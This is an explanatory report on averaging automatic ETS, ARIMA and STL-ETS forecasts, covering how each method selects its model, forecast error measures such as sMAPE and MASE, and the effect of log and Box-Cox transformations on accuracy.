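# Averaging automatic ETS, ARIMA and STL-ETS forecasts: when the simple average beats a single model

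## The three automatic methods and how their accuracy is measured

A time series is a sequence of observations at regular intervals, such as a shop's monthly sales or a country's yearly electricity output. Time series forecasting estimates later values from earlier ones. Two families of methods are the most common in automatic forecasting. Exponential smoothing, in use since the 1950s, forecasts from a weighted average of past observations, giving the most weight to recent ones. ARIMA models relate each observation to earlier observations and earlier forecast errors. Forecasters also use a hybrid approach, in which they remove the seasonal pattern, forecast what remains, and then restore the pattern.

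Much of the demand for automatic forecasting comes from business. Companies commonly have more than a thousand product lines to forecast at least once a month, as Hyndman and Khandakar noted in *Automatic Time Series Forecasting* (2008), and they may have nobody trained to model them. They can use one automatic method for everything, or run several and average the forecasts. This report is about which choice leads to smaller errors, and under what conditions.

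The averaging recipe is short. Fit each method to the history of the series, produce a forecast from each for every future period of interest, and take the mean period by period. With exponential smoothing (ETS), ARIMA and the seasonal hybrid (STL-ETS), the forecast is

$$\hat y^{\,\text{avg}}_{T+h|T} = \tfrac{1}{3}\left(\hat y^{\,\text{ETS}}_{T+h|T} + \hat y^{\,\text{ARIMA}}_{T+h|T} + \hat y^{\,\text{STL-ETS}}_{T+h|T}\right),$$

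where $T$ is the last observed period and $h$, the horizon, is the number of periods ahead. Each term is a point forecast, a single number with no statement of uncertainty. The methods in the average are its members, and together they form the pool. Equal weights make it a simple average.

Hyndman and Khandakar fitted ETS and ARIMA models to 55 years of US net electricity generation, ending in 2003. For 2013, the ETS model forecast 4,371 billion kilowatt-hours and the ARIMA model 4,529, which gives a simple average of 4,450. STL-ETS can't be included in this average because yearly data have no seasonal pattern to remove. The University of New Mexico lecture slides *Some practical forecasting issues* list all three methods together only for quarterly and monthly data. For weekly, daily and hourly series, they list ARIMA and STL-ETS but not plain ETS. Averaging all three is therefore mainly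 an option for quarterly and monthly series.

### Exponential smoothing

The simplest member of the ETS family tracks one quantity, the level $\ell_t$, and revises it whenever a new observation $y_t$ arrives:

$$\ell_t = \alpha y_t + (1-\alpha)\,\ell_{t-1}, \qquad \hat y_{t+h|t} = \ell_t .$$

The smoothing parameter $\alpha$ lies between 0 and 1. Substituting the equation into itself repeatedly shows that the level is a weighted average of all past observations, with weights multiplied by $1-\alpha$ at each step back. University of New Mexico slides on the method give the weights on the latest four observations as 0.2, 0.16, 0.128 and 0.102 when $\alpha = 0.2$, and 0.8, 0.16, 0.032 and 0.006 when $\alpha = 0.8$. At $\alpha = 1$ the forecast is the last observation. The forecast is the same at every horizon, so the method suits series with no trend or seasonality.

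Adding a trend and a season gives the Holt-Winters method. It keeps a slope $b_t$ and a set of seasonal terms $s_t$, one for each of the $m$ seasons in a year ($m = 12$ for monthly data). In the additive version,

$$\begin{aligned}
\ell_t &= \alpha(y_t - s_{t-m}) + (1-\alpha)(\ell_{t-1}+b_{t-1})\\
b_t &= \beta^*(\ell_t-\ell_{t-1}) + (1-\beta^*)\,b_{t-1}\\
s_t &= \gamma(y_t-\ell_{t-1}-b_{t-1}) + (1-\gamma)\,s_{t-m}\\
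\hat y_{t+h|t} &= \ell_t + h\,b_t + s_{t-m+h_m^+},
\end{aligned}$$

where $h_m^+ = [(h-1) \bmod m] + 1$ picks out the right season. Each line is a weighted average of fresh evidence and the old estimate. For the level, the fresh evidence is the new observation with its season taken out; for the slope, it is the latest change in level. The seasonal term for January moves only when a January arrives, by an amount that depends on $\gamma$. The forecast then extends the latest slope in a straight line and repeats the latest seasonal terms.

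The other models in the family are variations on these equations. The trend can be absent (N), additive (A) or damped (Ad), so that each period adds a smaller step than the one before. The season can be absent, additive (January is 20 units above the level) or multiplicative (January is 10% above it). The errors can be additive or multiplicative. Three letters name each model in the order error, trend, season, so ETS(A,N,N) is the flat-forecast method above and ETS(M,A,M) has multiplicative errors, a straight-line trend and a multiplicative season. Hyndman and Khandakar count 30 models, including those with multiplicative trends, which their software leaves out by default. Only the six fully additive models apply to series containing zeros or negative values.

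Damping can change long-horizon forecasts considerably. For monthly US bond yields, the software selected ETS(A,Ad,N) with a damping factor of 0.80. Since $0.80 + 0.80^2 + 0.80^3 + \dots$ is about 4, the forecast can never move further from the current level than about four times the current monthly slope.

How does software pick the form? It first estimates the smoothing parameters and the starting values of level, slope and season for each candidate by maximum likelihood, that is, by finding the values under which the observed data are most probable. For additive errors this amounts to minimising the sum of squared one-step errors, according to the textbook section *Estimation and model selection*. A more elaborate form always has more freedom to fit the past, so the software then compares candidates on a score with a penalty for each parameter. With maximised likelihood $L$, $k$ estimated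 parameters and $n$ observations,

$$\text{AIC} = -2\log L + 2k, \qquad \text{AICc} = \text{AIC} + \frac{2k(k+1)}{n-k-1},$$

and the lowest score wins. The electricity model has five parameters (two for smoothing, two starting values, one error variance) and 55 observations, so the correction is $60/49 = 1.22$, which takes its AIC from 634.04 to 635.27. On short seasonal series the correction bites much harder. With three years of monthly data, ETS(A,N,N) has three parameters and a correction of 0.75. ETS(A,A,A) has seventeen, mostly seasonal starting values, and a correction of 34. A short series needs a strong seasonal pattern before the software will choose a seasonal model.

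Hyndman and Khandakar considered holding back the latest observations and choosing the model that forecast them best, but a single series usually gives too few forecast errors for a reliable choice. Their 2008 algorithm used AIC instead, and later software uses AICc.

### ARIMA

ARIMA stands for autoregressive, integrated and moving average, and *ARIMA* (George, 2025) explains these terms as lagged observations, differencing and lagged errors. Differencing comes first because an ARIMA model needs a stationary series, one that is roughly horizontal with constant variance and no predictable long-run pattern. Most business series are not stationary, but taking the change from one period to the next often makes them so. For example, 100, 103, 107, 110 becomes 3, 4, 3. For a seasonal series, the forecaster can also subtract the value from the same season a year earlier.

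Write $z_t$ for the series after differencing. The non-seasonal model is

$$z_t = c + \phi_1 z_{t-1} + \dots + \phi_p z_{t-p} + \varepsilon_t + \theta_1 \varepsilon_{t-1} + \dots + \theta_q \varepsilon_{t-q}.$$

The $\phi$ terms carry forward part of the recent values. The $\theta$ terms carry forward part of the recent errors $\varepsilon$, so a surprise last month can still affect this month. To forecast, one sets future errors to zero, uses each forecast as an input to later ones, and sums the changes to return to the original series. The label ARIMA$(p,d,q)$ gives the number of autoregressive terms, differences and moving-average terms. A seasonal model adds a matching set, $(P,D,Q)_m$, at lags of whole years. When the model has one difference and a non-zero constant $c$, the forecasts drift up or down in a straight line.

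Choosing these six numbers used to be a matter for expert judgement. Hyndman and Khandakar's algorithm does it in two stages.

1. Statistical tests fix the amount of differencing. For seasonal data, an extended Canova-Hansen test looks at whether the seasonal pattern changes enough over time to need a seasonal difference, which sets $D$ to 0 or 1. Repeated KPSS tests then set $d$. A KPSS test checks for a unit root, the property that makes a series wander without returning to a fixed level. If the test finds one, the algorithm differences the series and tests again, stopping at the first insignificant result.
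2. A stepwise search fixes $p$, $q$, $P$ and $Q$. The algorithm fits four starting models, from one with no autoregressive or moving-average terms up to ARIMA$(2,d,2)(1,D,1)_m$, and keeps the best. It then tries up to seventeen neighbours of that model, changing an order by one, changing two together, or adding or removing the constant. Whenever a neighbour scores better, it becomes the new centre and the search repeats. When no neighbour improves the score, the search ends.

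The algorithm has two stages because differencing changes the data on which the likelihood is based, so AIC values at different levels of differencing are not comparable. The paper reports that workarounds lead to too many differences, which harms forecasts. It also favors tests that presume no unit root, so the algorithm differences only when the data provide evidence of one.

The algorithm uses a stepwise search that fits only some of the possible models, because fitting them all would take too long. With $p$ and $q$ up to 5 and $P$ and $Q$ up to 2, there are 324 combinations of orders before considering the constant. The algorithm also discards any model too close to non-stationarity or too hard to estimate. This search can miss the model with the best score overall, and few users check whether it has. Later versions keep the design. *ARIMA modelling in R*, a textbook section, describes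 up to two differences, chosen with KPSS tests, followed by a stepwise search on AICc. R Documentation's *Estimate an ARIMA model* gives AICc as the default criterion, with $p+q+P+Q$ at most 6. CRAN's *Package ‘fable’* (2026) provides automatic ETS and ARIMA, with tools for combining them.

### STL-ETS

STL, short for "seasonal-trend decomposition procedure based on loess", splits a series into trend, seasonal pattern and remainder. Cleveland and colleagues published it in 1990. Loess, or local regression, smooths the series at each date by fitting a low-order curve to nearby observations, giving the nearest the most weight, and taking the curve's value at that date.

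The procedure runs in two loops, as ArcGIS's *Seasonal-Trend decomposition using LOESS* describes. The inner loop estimates the seasonal pattern by smoothing all the Januaries as one short series, all the Februaries as another, and so on. It then removes that pattern, smooths what is left to get the trend, and repeats with the improved trend. The outer loop gives outliers less weight, so that one unusual month does not distort the pattern. The result depends on a few window lengths. The inputs listed in statsmodels' *Seasonal-Trend decomposition using LOESS (STL)* include a seasonal window and a trend window, which is usually around one and a half times as long. A short seasonal window lets the pattern change quickly from year to year, while a very long one, or the "periodic" setting in R, keeps it the same throughout.

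Turning this into a forecast takes a few more steps. The additive decomposition is $y_t = \hat S_t + \hat A_t$, where $\hat S_t$ is the seasonal part and $\hat A_t$, the seasonally adjusted series, is trend plus remainder. Software fits a non-seasonal ETS model to $\hat A_t$, picking the form by the same kind of score as before. For the seasonal part it repeats the last estimated year, and it adds the two together:

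$$\hat y_{T+h|T} = \hat A_{T+h|T} + \hat S_{T-m+h_m^+}.$$

According to OTexts' *Forecasting with decomposition*, any non-seasonal method could forecast the seasonally adjusted series. The R function that carries out the whole procedure in one call uses ETS by default, and the textbook says some companies use it for all their operational forecasts.

### Where the three part company

The methods differ most in how they treat a seasonal pattern that changes. In ETS, the parameter $\gamma$, estimated from the data, sets the speed of change. For quarterly UK car production, Hyndman and Khandakar's software estimated $\gamma = 0.0001$, in effect a fixed pattern; for monthly overseas visitors to Australia, it estimated 0.19. In an ARIMA model with a seasonal difference, next January's forecast starts from last January's value, and the seasonal moving-average terms determine how much earlier Januaries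 also count. Without a seasonal difference, ARIMA can represent seasonality only through terms whose effect fades, so the pattern shrinks at long horizons. In STL-ETS, the user sets a window length that controls how the pattern changes in the past, and the forecasts repeat the final year's pattern. The smoother uses years before and after each date, which makes the estimate steadier in the middle of the series, but for the final year it can use only earlier years.

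When seasonal swings grow with the level of the series, ETS can model them directly with a multiplicative seasonal component. ARIMA and additive STL cannot, so forecasters often take logs before using them.

The methods also estimate trends differently. In the electricity example, which has no seasonality, the ARIMA model had a drift of 66 billion kilowatt-hours a year, close to average growth over the whole record. The ETS model's slope moved about a fifth of the way toward the latest growth each year and ended at 52 billion. Both values are reasonable, and the difference between them accounts for most of the gap between the forecasts a decade ahead. STL-ETS also takes its trend from an ETS model, possibly of a different form because it is fitted to seasonally adjusted data.

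The ETS and ARIMA families overlap, but neither contains the other. Hyndman and Khandakar call it a myth that exponential smoothing is a special case of ARIMA. The linear ETS models have ARIMA equivalents, but the multiplicative ones do not, and many ARIMA models have no ETS equivalent. Every ETS model is non-stationary, whereas some ARIMA models return to a fixed mean.

A forecaster cannot use AICc to choose between ETS and ARIMA models. The two families calculate their likelihoods differently, so the ETS model's score of 635 and the ARIMA model's 580 for the electricity series are not comparable. AICc only ranks models within a family. To choose between families, a forecaster needs held-back data to test them on, or a reason to avoid choosing.

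### Why the selected model keeps changing

Automatic selection returns one model even when another scores almost as well. AICc is calculated from a finite sample, so it is noisy. If two model forms score within a point of each other, a few new observations can reverse their order, and the forecast can jump from flat to rising even though nothing unusual has happened in the series.

Katz (2026), in *When Should Forecasting Models Be Re-Specified?*, measured how often this happens in ETS, using monthly series from M4, a 2018 forecasting competition with 100,000 series. At each of 36 successive months, Katz fitted models to the latest 36 observations and forecast three months ahead. When the software re-chose the form every four months, the form changed at about three of the eight selections after the initial one, even though most of the fitting window stayed the same from one selection to the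 next.

Re-choosing the ETS form every month barely improved accuracy. Across 47,982 series, choosing the form once and then re-estimating only its parameters raised the average error by 0.87% compared with re-choosing every month, and re-choosing every eight months raised it by 0.06%. Forecasts also changed less from month to month when the form stayed the same. *Stabilizing distribution-free probabilistic forecasts* (2026) notes that Spiliotis and Petropoulos reported a similar gain in stability in 2024. Katz compared forms only within the ETS family, so the small loss of accuracy from keeping an old ETS form doesn't indicate the size of the gap between ETS and ARIMA.

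ARIMA selection looks unstable as well. *Bayesian order identification of ARMA models with projection predictive inference* (2022) simulated 100 series of 500 observations from each of several known models and ran R's automatic ARIMA function on each series. The function chose widely different orders for series from the same model, and in a seasonal example it found no seasonal component. The paper promotes a rival procedure, which is some reason for caution, but 500 observations is far more than most business series have.

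The instability of model selection is one of the standard arguments for combining forecasts. *Combining time series models for forecasting* (2004) argues that picking one model adds variability to the forecast. In *Time series models for forecasting*, Chen and Yang (2007) proposed ways to measure how unstable the selection is for a given series, and advised combining when instability is high. When it is low, selecting one model can do as well or better. In a simple average of three forecasts, a sudden change in one forecast moves the result by only a third as much. Whether the errors also get smaller depends on how the errors of the three forecasts are related.

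### Training data, test data and benchmarks

To compare methods fairly, a forecaster fits them to a training period and measures their errors only on a later test period. *Operational Research* (2023), a survey of that field, treats this as the main rule of forecast evaluation. The rule covers every step of data preparation. STL, for example, smooths using observations from both sides of each date, so decomposing the full series before splitting it leaks information from the test period into the training data.

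A single split gives a fixed-origin evaluation, and its result may depend on the date chosen. In a rolling-origin evaluation, the forecaster moves the split forward step by step, refits, forecasts again and averages the errors. For example, *The Nixtlaverse* (2026), a paper on a set of open-source forecasting libraries, reports tests at three non-overlapping origins with a 28-day horizon, with every model re-estimated each time. The extra computing time is worthwhile because the ranking of methods can depend on the origin. In *Some forecasting principles from the M4 competition*, Castle, Doornik and Hendry (2019) moved the origin through the last twelve observations of the yearly competition series and found that the ranking could change from one subsample to another.

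Forecast errors mean little without a simple benchmark to compare them with. The naive forecast repeats the last observation. When a series moves by purely random steps, no method can beat the naive forecast except by luck. *Forecast Evaluation for Data Scientists* (Hewamalage, Ackermann and Bergmeir, 2022) stresses this point to machine-learning researchers who leave the benchmark out. The seasonal naive forecast repeats the value from the same season a year before. The M4 organisers used a version of the naive forecast called Naive2, which tests for seasonality, divides out any seasonal pattern it finds, applies the naive forecast, and multiplies the pattern back in.

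The Theta method is a tougher benchmark. It had the best score on the symmetric percentage error in M3, a competition on 3,003 series whose results appeared in 2000. After any seasonal adjustment, the forecaster

1. fits a straight line to the series by least squares and notes its slope $\hat\tau$;
2. subtracts half of that trend, leaving $y_t - \tfrac12\hat\tau(t-1)$;
3. forecasts the remainder with simple exponential smoothing, which gives a flat line;
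4. adds the half-trend back, extended into the future.

The result is simple exponential smoothing plus a drift of $\hat\tau/2$ per period. Castle and colleagues attribute much of the method's success to the damping, but they call the choice of exactly one half arbitrary.

### Five measures of error

Write $e_t = y_t - \hat y_t$ for the error in test period $t$, and $H$ for the number of test periods. Two measures stay in the units of the data:

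$$\text{RMSE} = \sqrt{\tfrac1H\textstyle\sum e_t^2}, \qquad \text{MAE} = \tfrac1H\textstyle\sum |e_t| .$$

These work well for one series, but an average over many would depend mostly on whichever series has the largest numbers. Two scale-free measures get round that:

$$\text{sMAPE} = \frac{100}{H}\sum \frac{|e_t|}{(|y_t|+|\hat y_t|)/2}, \qquad \text{MASE} = \frac{\text{MAE}}{\bar d}.$$

Here $\bar d$ is the average size, ignoring sign, of the change from one year to the next in the same season of the training period. It equals the average error that the seasonal naive forecast would have made there. A value below 1 means a smaller error than that. M4 ranked its point forecasts on a combination of the two, the overall weighted average, as University of Nicosia's *M4 competition* page sets out:

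$$\text{OWA} = \frac12\left(\frac{\text{sMAPE}}{\text{sMAPE}_{\text{Naive2}}} + \frac{\text{MASE}}{\text{MASE}_{\text{Naive2}}}\right).$$

The competition averaged sMAPE and MASE over the series before dividing.

For example, an invented quarterly series has training values of 80, 100, 120 and 100 in the first year and 90, 108, 132 and 110 in the second. The year-on-year changes are 10, 8, 12 and 10, so the MASE denominator is 10.

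| | Quarter 1 | Quarter 2 | MAE | RMSE | sMAPE | MASE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual value | 100 | 120 | | | | |
| Forecast | 96 | 126 | 5.0 | 5.1 | 4.5% | 0.50 |
| Seasonal naive | 90 | 108 | 11.0 | 11.0 | 10.5% | 1.10 |

To keep the calculation short, we use the seasonal naive as the benchmark instead of Naive2. OWA is then the mean of $4.48/10.53 = 0.43$ and $0.50/1.10 = 0.45$, which is 0.44, so the forecast's error is a little under half the benchmark's.

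sMAPE has a poor reputation among statisticians, and it has earned it. It began as a repair. The ordinary percentage error divides by the actual value alone, so a forecast of 150 against an actual of 100 is 50% wrong, while a forecast of 100 against an actual of 150 is only 33% wrong. Armstrong proposed dividing by the average of the two in 1985. The asymmetry is easy to get backwards: in R-bloggers' *Errors on percentage errors*, Hyndman admits that a 2006 paper with Anne Koehler had it the wrong way round.

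The fix introduced another bias. With an actual value of 100, a forecast of 110 has an sMAPE of 9.5%, and a forecast of 90 has one of 10.5%. Because sMAPE is larger for the same miss when the forecast is too low, a method that forecasts slightly too high gets a small undeserved advantage. sMAPE also depends on where zero lies. Adding 1,000 to every number in the table's first two rows leaves the errors unchanged but lowers sMAPE from 4.5% to about 0.4%. When the actual value is zero, any non-zero forecast has an sMAPE of 200%, however close it is. Hyndman and Koehler (2006), in *Another look at measures of forecast accuracy*, found that the version then in use, which lacked absolute values in the denominator, could be negative.

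They proposed MASE in that paper as the replacement. It penalizes forecasts equally for being too high or too low, and adding a constant to the series leaves it unchanged. But if a series barely changed from year to year in training, the denominator is tiny and its MASE can dominate an average over many series. If the series repeated itself exactly, MASE is infinite; Castle and colleagues set it to zero in that case. The scale also comes from a fixed short-range comparison, so scaled errors several years ahead will often exceed 1 under any method. Hewamalage and colleagues therefore warn against comparing MASE between data sets with different horizons.

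RMSE and MAE can also rank forecasts differently for a reason unrelated to scale. Expected squared error is smallest when the forecast is the mean of the possible outcomes, and expected absolute error is smallest when it is the median. The two are equal if the outcomes are symmetric. If the outcomes have a long tail of high values, as sales often do, the mean is above the median and the forecaster has to choose which to aim for. Fitting a model to logged data and converting the forecasts back usually gives the median, so a forecaster who does this may have chosen the median without noticing.

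## Taking logs before fitting and converting the forecasts back

Forecasters often take the logarithm of a series before fitting a model, usually because the seasonal swing grows with the level. Suppose a shop sells 100 units in a normal month and 130 in December, and ten years later sells 400 and 520. The December peak has grown from 30 units to 120, but it is 30% above normal both times. In natural logs the two peaks have the same height, since $\log 130 - \log 100$ and $\log 520 - \log 400$ are both about 0.26. A fixed difference in logs always means a fixed percentage difference in the original units.

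STL and ARIMA need logs because they build a series by addition. With a long seasonal window, additive STL would give every December in the shop's history a peak of roughly 75 units, too high for the early years and too low for the latest. A short window lets the peak grow through the history, but the forecast then repeats the final year's peak in units while the trend keeps rising. A seasonal ARIMA model starts next December's forecast from last December's value, so the size of the peak is about right. But the model assumes that its errors have constant variance, and if they grow with sales, the large recent errors dominate the coefficient estimates.

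ETS can fit the shop's sales without logs, using multiplicative seasonality and errors. The example code in the textbook section *12.4 Forecast combinations* fits ETS to the original data and ARIMA to the logs.

Logs also change the trend, because a straight line on the log scale is compound growth in the original units. If a series stands at 100 and is rising by 5 a year, a straight line reaches 150 after ten years, while growth of 5% a year reaches 163. Because ETS software leaves out multiplicative trends by default, a pool with ETS on the original data and ARIMA on logs can contain both linear and compound growth for the same series. The transformation can also change which ARIMA model a forecaster picks. For US net interest payments, Nelson and Granger (1979), in *Experience with using the Box-Cox transformation when forecasting economic time series*, identified a model with one difference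 on logs but two on the original data. Only the model with two differences projects the latest growth forward.

The log of zero is undefined, so a series with zeros needs some adjustment first, such as adding 1 to every value. Exponentials are always positive, so a forecaster who works in logs never forecasts a negative price. Forecasters can also adjust directly for some causes of growth, such as inflation and population. The textbook section *3.2 Transformations and adjustments* recommends dividing money values by a price index, and using figures per head where population drives the total, before any modelling. A series adjusted this way may not need logs.

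### From logs back to the original units

A model fitted to logs produces a forecast of the log, $w$. The obvious way to convert it back to the original units is to take its exponential, $e^w$, which gives the median of the possible outcomes. The exponential preserves order, so if half of the outcomes on the log scale lie above $w$, half of the outcomes in the original units lie above $e^w$.

The mean is higher. Take a log-scale error of 0.3 in either direction. An error of +0.3 multiplies the outcome by 1.35, and one of −0.3 multiplies it by 0.74. The two average 1.045, so the misses on the high side are larger than those on the low side. When the log-scale errors follow a normal distribution with standard deviation $s$, the exact relation is

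$$\text{median} = e^{w}, \qquad \text{mean} = e^{w}\,e^{s^2/2}.$$

Multiplying by the factor $e^{s^2/2}$ is called bias adjustment. The factor is 1.005 for $s = 0.1$ and 1.046 for $s = 0.3$. The adjustment grows with the horizon because forecast errors do. If the log of a monthly series moves in purely random steps with a standard deviation of 0.05, then $s$ is 0.05 one month ahead and $0.05 \times \sqrt{36} = 0.3$ three years ahead. The mean is then 0.1% above the median at one month and 4.6% above it at three years. The textbook's example is a 50-year forecast of egg prices, where the bias-adjusted line moves well away from the unadjusted one.

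Other transformations need other factors. R-bloggers' *The forecast mean after back-transformation* (2014) derives a general approximation from a Taylor series. If $f$ is the function that undoes the transformation, the mean is roughly

$$f(w) + \tfrac12 s^2 f''(w).$$

For logs, this gives $e^w(1 + s^2/2)$. The approximate and exact factors are close at $s = 0.3$ (1.045 and 1.046) but differ more at $s = 1$ (1.5 and 1.65).

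The median forecast suits MAE and MASE, and the mean suits RMSE. If a company adds up separate sales forecasts for two regions, the means add up to the mean of the total, but the medians don't add up to its median. With a median of 100 in each region, $s = 0.3$ and independent errors, the median of the total is about 204 rather than 200.

An average of several methods can easily mix means and medians. An ETS model fitted to the original data estimates the mean, while ARIMA and STL-ETS models fitted to logs give the median unless their converted forecasts are adjusted. Suppose all three agree on a median of 100 and a log-scale standard deviation of $s = 0.3$. ETS then forecasts 104.6 and the others forecast 100, so the simple average is 101.5, which is neither the median nor the mean. At $s = 0.1$ the average is 100.2, a negligible difference, so the mixture matters for volatile series and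 long horizons. If the error measure calls for the mean, the forecaster can avoid the mixture by adjusting both logged forecasts. If it calls for the median, they can stay unadjusted, but the forecaster also has to take the median of the ETS forecast distribution.

### The Box-Cox family

Logs can be too strong. If swings grow with the level but less than in proportion, taking logs makes the early swings the larger ones. The Box-Cox family, which Box and Cox proposed in 1964, offers a range of transformations between no change and logs, and beyond:

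$$w_t = \frac{y_t^{\lambda}-1}{\lambda}.$$

The Box-Cox transformation is $w = (y^\lambda - 1)/\lambda$. At $\lambda = 0$ this would divide by zero, so the transformation uses the natural log instead, which the formula approaches as $\lambda$ goes to 0. At $\lambda = 1$ the formula only subtracts 1 from every value, so the shape of the series doesn't change. At $\lambda = 1/2$ it is a square root with some rescaling. The inverse is $(\lambda w + 1)^{1/\lambda}$, or $e^w$ when $\lambda = 0$. Converting a forecast back this way gives a median, and the gap to the mean shrinks as $\lambda$ approaches 1. For the square root and normal errors, the mean is the median plus $s^2/4$ at any forecast level, where $s^2$ is the forecast variance on the transformed scale.

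The forecaster can set $\lambda$ by eye, choosing the value that makes the seasonal swings about equal across the series, or let software estimate it. For Australian monthly electricity demand, the textbook uses 0.30 and its software picks 0.265, but any value from 0 to 0.5 would give similar results. The textbook recommends choosing a simple value and says many series need no transformation.

### Averaging in the original units or in logs

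The simple average here is the mean of the forecasts in the original units. Averaging the log-scale forecasts and taking the exponential of the result gives the geometric mean instead. For forecasts of 100, 110 and 130, the simple average is $340/3 = 113.3$ and the geometric mean is $(100 \times 110 \times 130)^{1/3} = 112.7$.

The geometric mean is never larger than the ordinary average. The relative gap is about half the variance of the logged forecasts, so it grows as the members disagree more. Here it is 0.6%. With forecasts of 100, 150 and 250, which are quite possible several years ahead when one member has a steep trend, the ordinary average is 166.7 and the geometric mean is 155.4. Log-scale averaging therefore reduces the effect of a single forecast that is far too high, but it increases the effect of one that is far too low. If the three forecasts are 10, 110 and 130, the ordinary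 average is 83.3 and the geometric mean is only 52.3. The geometric mean also can't be computed if ETS extends a falling linear trend below zero, because a negative forecast has no log.

In practice forecasters convert first and average afterwards. Code in R-bloggers' *A forecast ensemble benchmark*, for example, fits ETS, ARIMA and the Theta method without any transformation and averages their forecasts in the original units. Converting first also lets each model use its own scale. It simplifies bias adjustment too, since each model fitted to logs has its own estimate of $s$. After averaging on the log scale, the forecaster would need the error variance of the combination, which no single model estimates.

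### What the R packages return

Two R packages by overlapping teams have opposite defaults for bias adjustment. In the older one, forecast, the user passes a value of $\lambda$ to the fitting function, or asks for an automatic choice, and the package converts the forecasts back. RDocumentation's *BoxCox*, for version 8.22.0, lists the bias adjustment as off by default, so the point forecasts are medians. The combination code in *12.4 Forecast combinations* turns it on for ARIMA, so that model's point forecasts are means, like those of the unlogged ETS.

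In the newer package, fable, the user writes the transformation into the model formula, for instance as log(trips) or log(trips + 1). The software works out the inverse, converts the forecasts back and applies the Taylor adjustment, so the point forecasts are means. Medians are available from the forecast interval at level zero. Commercial software varies too. According to SAS's *The ESM Procedure*, its exponential smoothing routine returns means by default and medians on request. Moving the same log model from one package to another may therefore shift the forecasts by a few percent at long horizons.

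Weighting members by the inverse of their error variance can also cause trouble when some are fitted to logged data and others are not, because their errors are on different scales. For example, if a series is near 500 and two models are both wrong by about 3%, the errors have a standard deviation of 15 for the unlogged model and 0.03 for the logged one. Comparing those numbers directly would give the logged model about 250,000 times the weight. The companion package fabletools has a function that computes inverse-variance weights, and its developers recently changed it to measure errors in the original units instead of on each model's scale. Equal weights avoid the problem because they don't depend on the errors.

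### Transforming every series automatically

The only experiment here that tests whether transforming the data makes forecasts more accurate for all three members comes from a blog post, freerangestats.info's *Does seasonally adjusting first help forecasting?* (2017). The blogger fitted automatic ETS and ARIMA to 2,977 quarterly and monthly series from the M3 competition and a tourism forecasting competition, with and without a Box-Cox transformation, and with and without a prior STL adjustment. The software chose $\lambda$ between 0 and 1 for each series. Each model forecast the official test period, which was eight quarters or 18 to 24 months. The table gives each method's average MASE after the blogger dropped its best and worst tenth of results.

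| Method | Automatic Box-Cox | No transformation |
|---|---|---|
| ETS | 0.987 | 0.976 |
| ARIMA | 1.020 | 0.993 |
| STL-ETS | 0.993 | 0.992 |
| STL, then ARIMA | 0.987 | 0.976 |

The transformation raised the error of ETS by 1.1% and that of ARIMA by 2.7%, and did not change that of STL-ETS. The blogger was understandably surprised by the ARIMA result, because ARIMA assumes a constant variance and should have gained the most. ETS had less to gain because it could already choose multiplicative seasonality without a transformation.

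These differences are small next to the variation between series, and they come from a single test period per series. They also concern only one policy, estimating $\lambda$ for every series and applying it whether or not the swings grow. An unnecessary transformation adds a parameter to estimate and changes the shape of the trend, possibly with no benefit. The blogger got very erratic forecasts for series containing zeros when $\lambda$ was below 0.5, so the experiment kept $\lambda$ at 0.5 or above for those series. A guest post on R-bloggers, *Lambda (Box-Cox transformation parameter) value for forecasting using ARIMA*, gives weaker evidence in the same direction. The same kind of automatic $\lambda$ lowered ARIMA's RMSE on 468 of 999 series from the first M competition, slightly fewer than half.

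Beaumont (2014), in *Data transforms with exponential smoothing methods of forecasting*, found a result in the other direction for exponential smoothing. The paper tried several transforms of the data or the forecast errors on M3 series. On the monthly series, some transforms did significantly better than no transform. On the annual and quarterly series, the significant differences were on a measure that scores the whole forecast distribution, which is weak evidence about point forecasts. The monthly result seems to conflict with the blog's, which also covers the M3 monthly data, but the two may be compatible. Beaumont compared no transform with the better ones among several, whereas the blog tested a single automatic rule. At least one of several transforms is more likely to beat no transform than one chosen in advance.

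Two successful exponential smoothing methods include a Box-Cox transformation, but their results don't isolate its effect. Bergmeir, Hyndman and Benitez transform the series, split it with STL, resample the remainder to make many artificial versions of the series, fit exponential smoothing to each, and average the forecasts. Their method consistently beat ordinary exponential smoothing on M3, but the averaging alone could explain the improvement. *Automatic forecasting with a modified exponential smoothing state space framework* (De Livera, 2010) combines a Box-Cox transformation and a correction for correlated errors in one model. That model was competitive with the best methods in the first and third M competitions, but this result doesn't separate the effects of the two changes.

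### When logs help ARIMA models

The evidence on ARIMA is older and more extensive. Nelson and Granger took 21 monthly or quarterly US economic series and held back the last 20 observations of each. They fitted ARIMA models to the original data, to logs, and to data transformed with a $\lambda$ estimated by maximum likelihood, then forecast one to ten periods ahead.

When Nelson and Granger simply reversed the transformation, the estimated $\lambda$ lowered the RMSE by an average of less than 1% at one, five and ten periods ahead. Logs did better, with an average RMSE 1.6% below that of untransformed data at one period ahead, 5% below at five and 7% below at ten. Nelson and Granger concluded that the transformations were usually not worth the extra effort and cost. That was fair for estimating $\lambda$ with 1970s computers, but it seems harsh on logs, which need no estimation. However, they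 say they chose the 21 series fairly haphazardly, and each series supplied only 11 overlapping forecasts at ten periods ahead.

Their simulations suggest why the estimated $\lambda$ performed badly. When they estimated $\lambda$ from 100 observations of artificial series for which the right value was 1 (no transformation), the approximate 95% range of the estimates was −0.18 to 2.08, which includes both 0 (logs) and 2 (squaring). When the right value was 0, the estimates were much tighter, all between −0.20 and 0.22. In addition, hardly any of the real series became normal under any $\lambda$, though the maximum likelihood method assumes that one value will make them so.

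Lütkepohl and Xu (2009), in *The Role of the Log Transformation in Forecasting Economic Variables*, compared forecasts from models fitted to levels and to logs. The models were autoregressions on first differences, which are ARIMA models without moving-average terms. In simulations where the logs had constant variance and the levels did not, taking logs made forecasts far more accurate if the series also had a strong upward drift, but made little difference without drift. In the setting most favourable to logs, the model in levels had more than ten times the mean squared error four periods ahead, or over three times the RMSE. In simulations where the levels had constant variance, taking logs always made forecasts less accurate, with up to six times the mean squared error.

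Results on real data were split in the same way. For nine stock indices, logs usually helped, in several cases cutting the squared error by more than 20%. Logs also did well overall for the GDP of seven countries, and for Belgium the squared error four quarters ahead was in some cases less than a tenth of the levels model's. Japan was the exception, where logs gave significantly worse forecasts in some periods. Results differed most for consumer spending, where logs cut the squared error four quarters ahead by more than 80% in one sample for Norway but made it more than five times as large for the UK.

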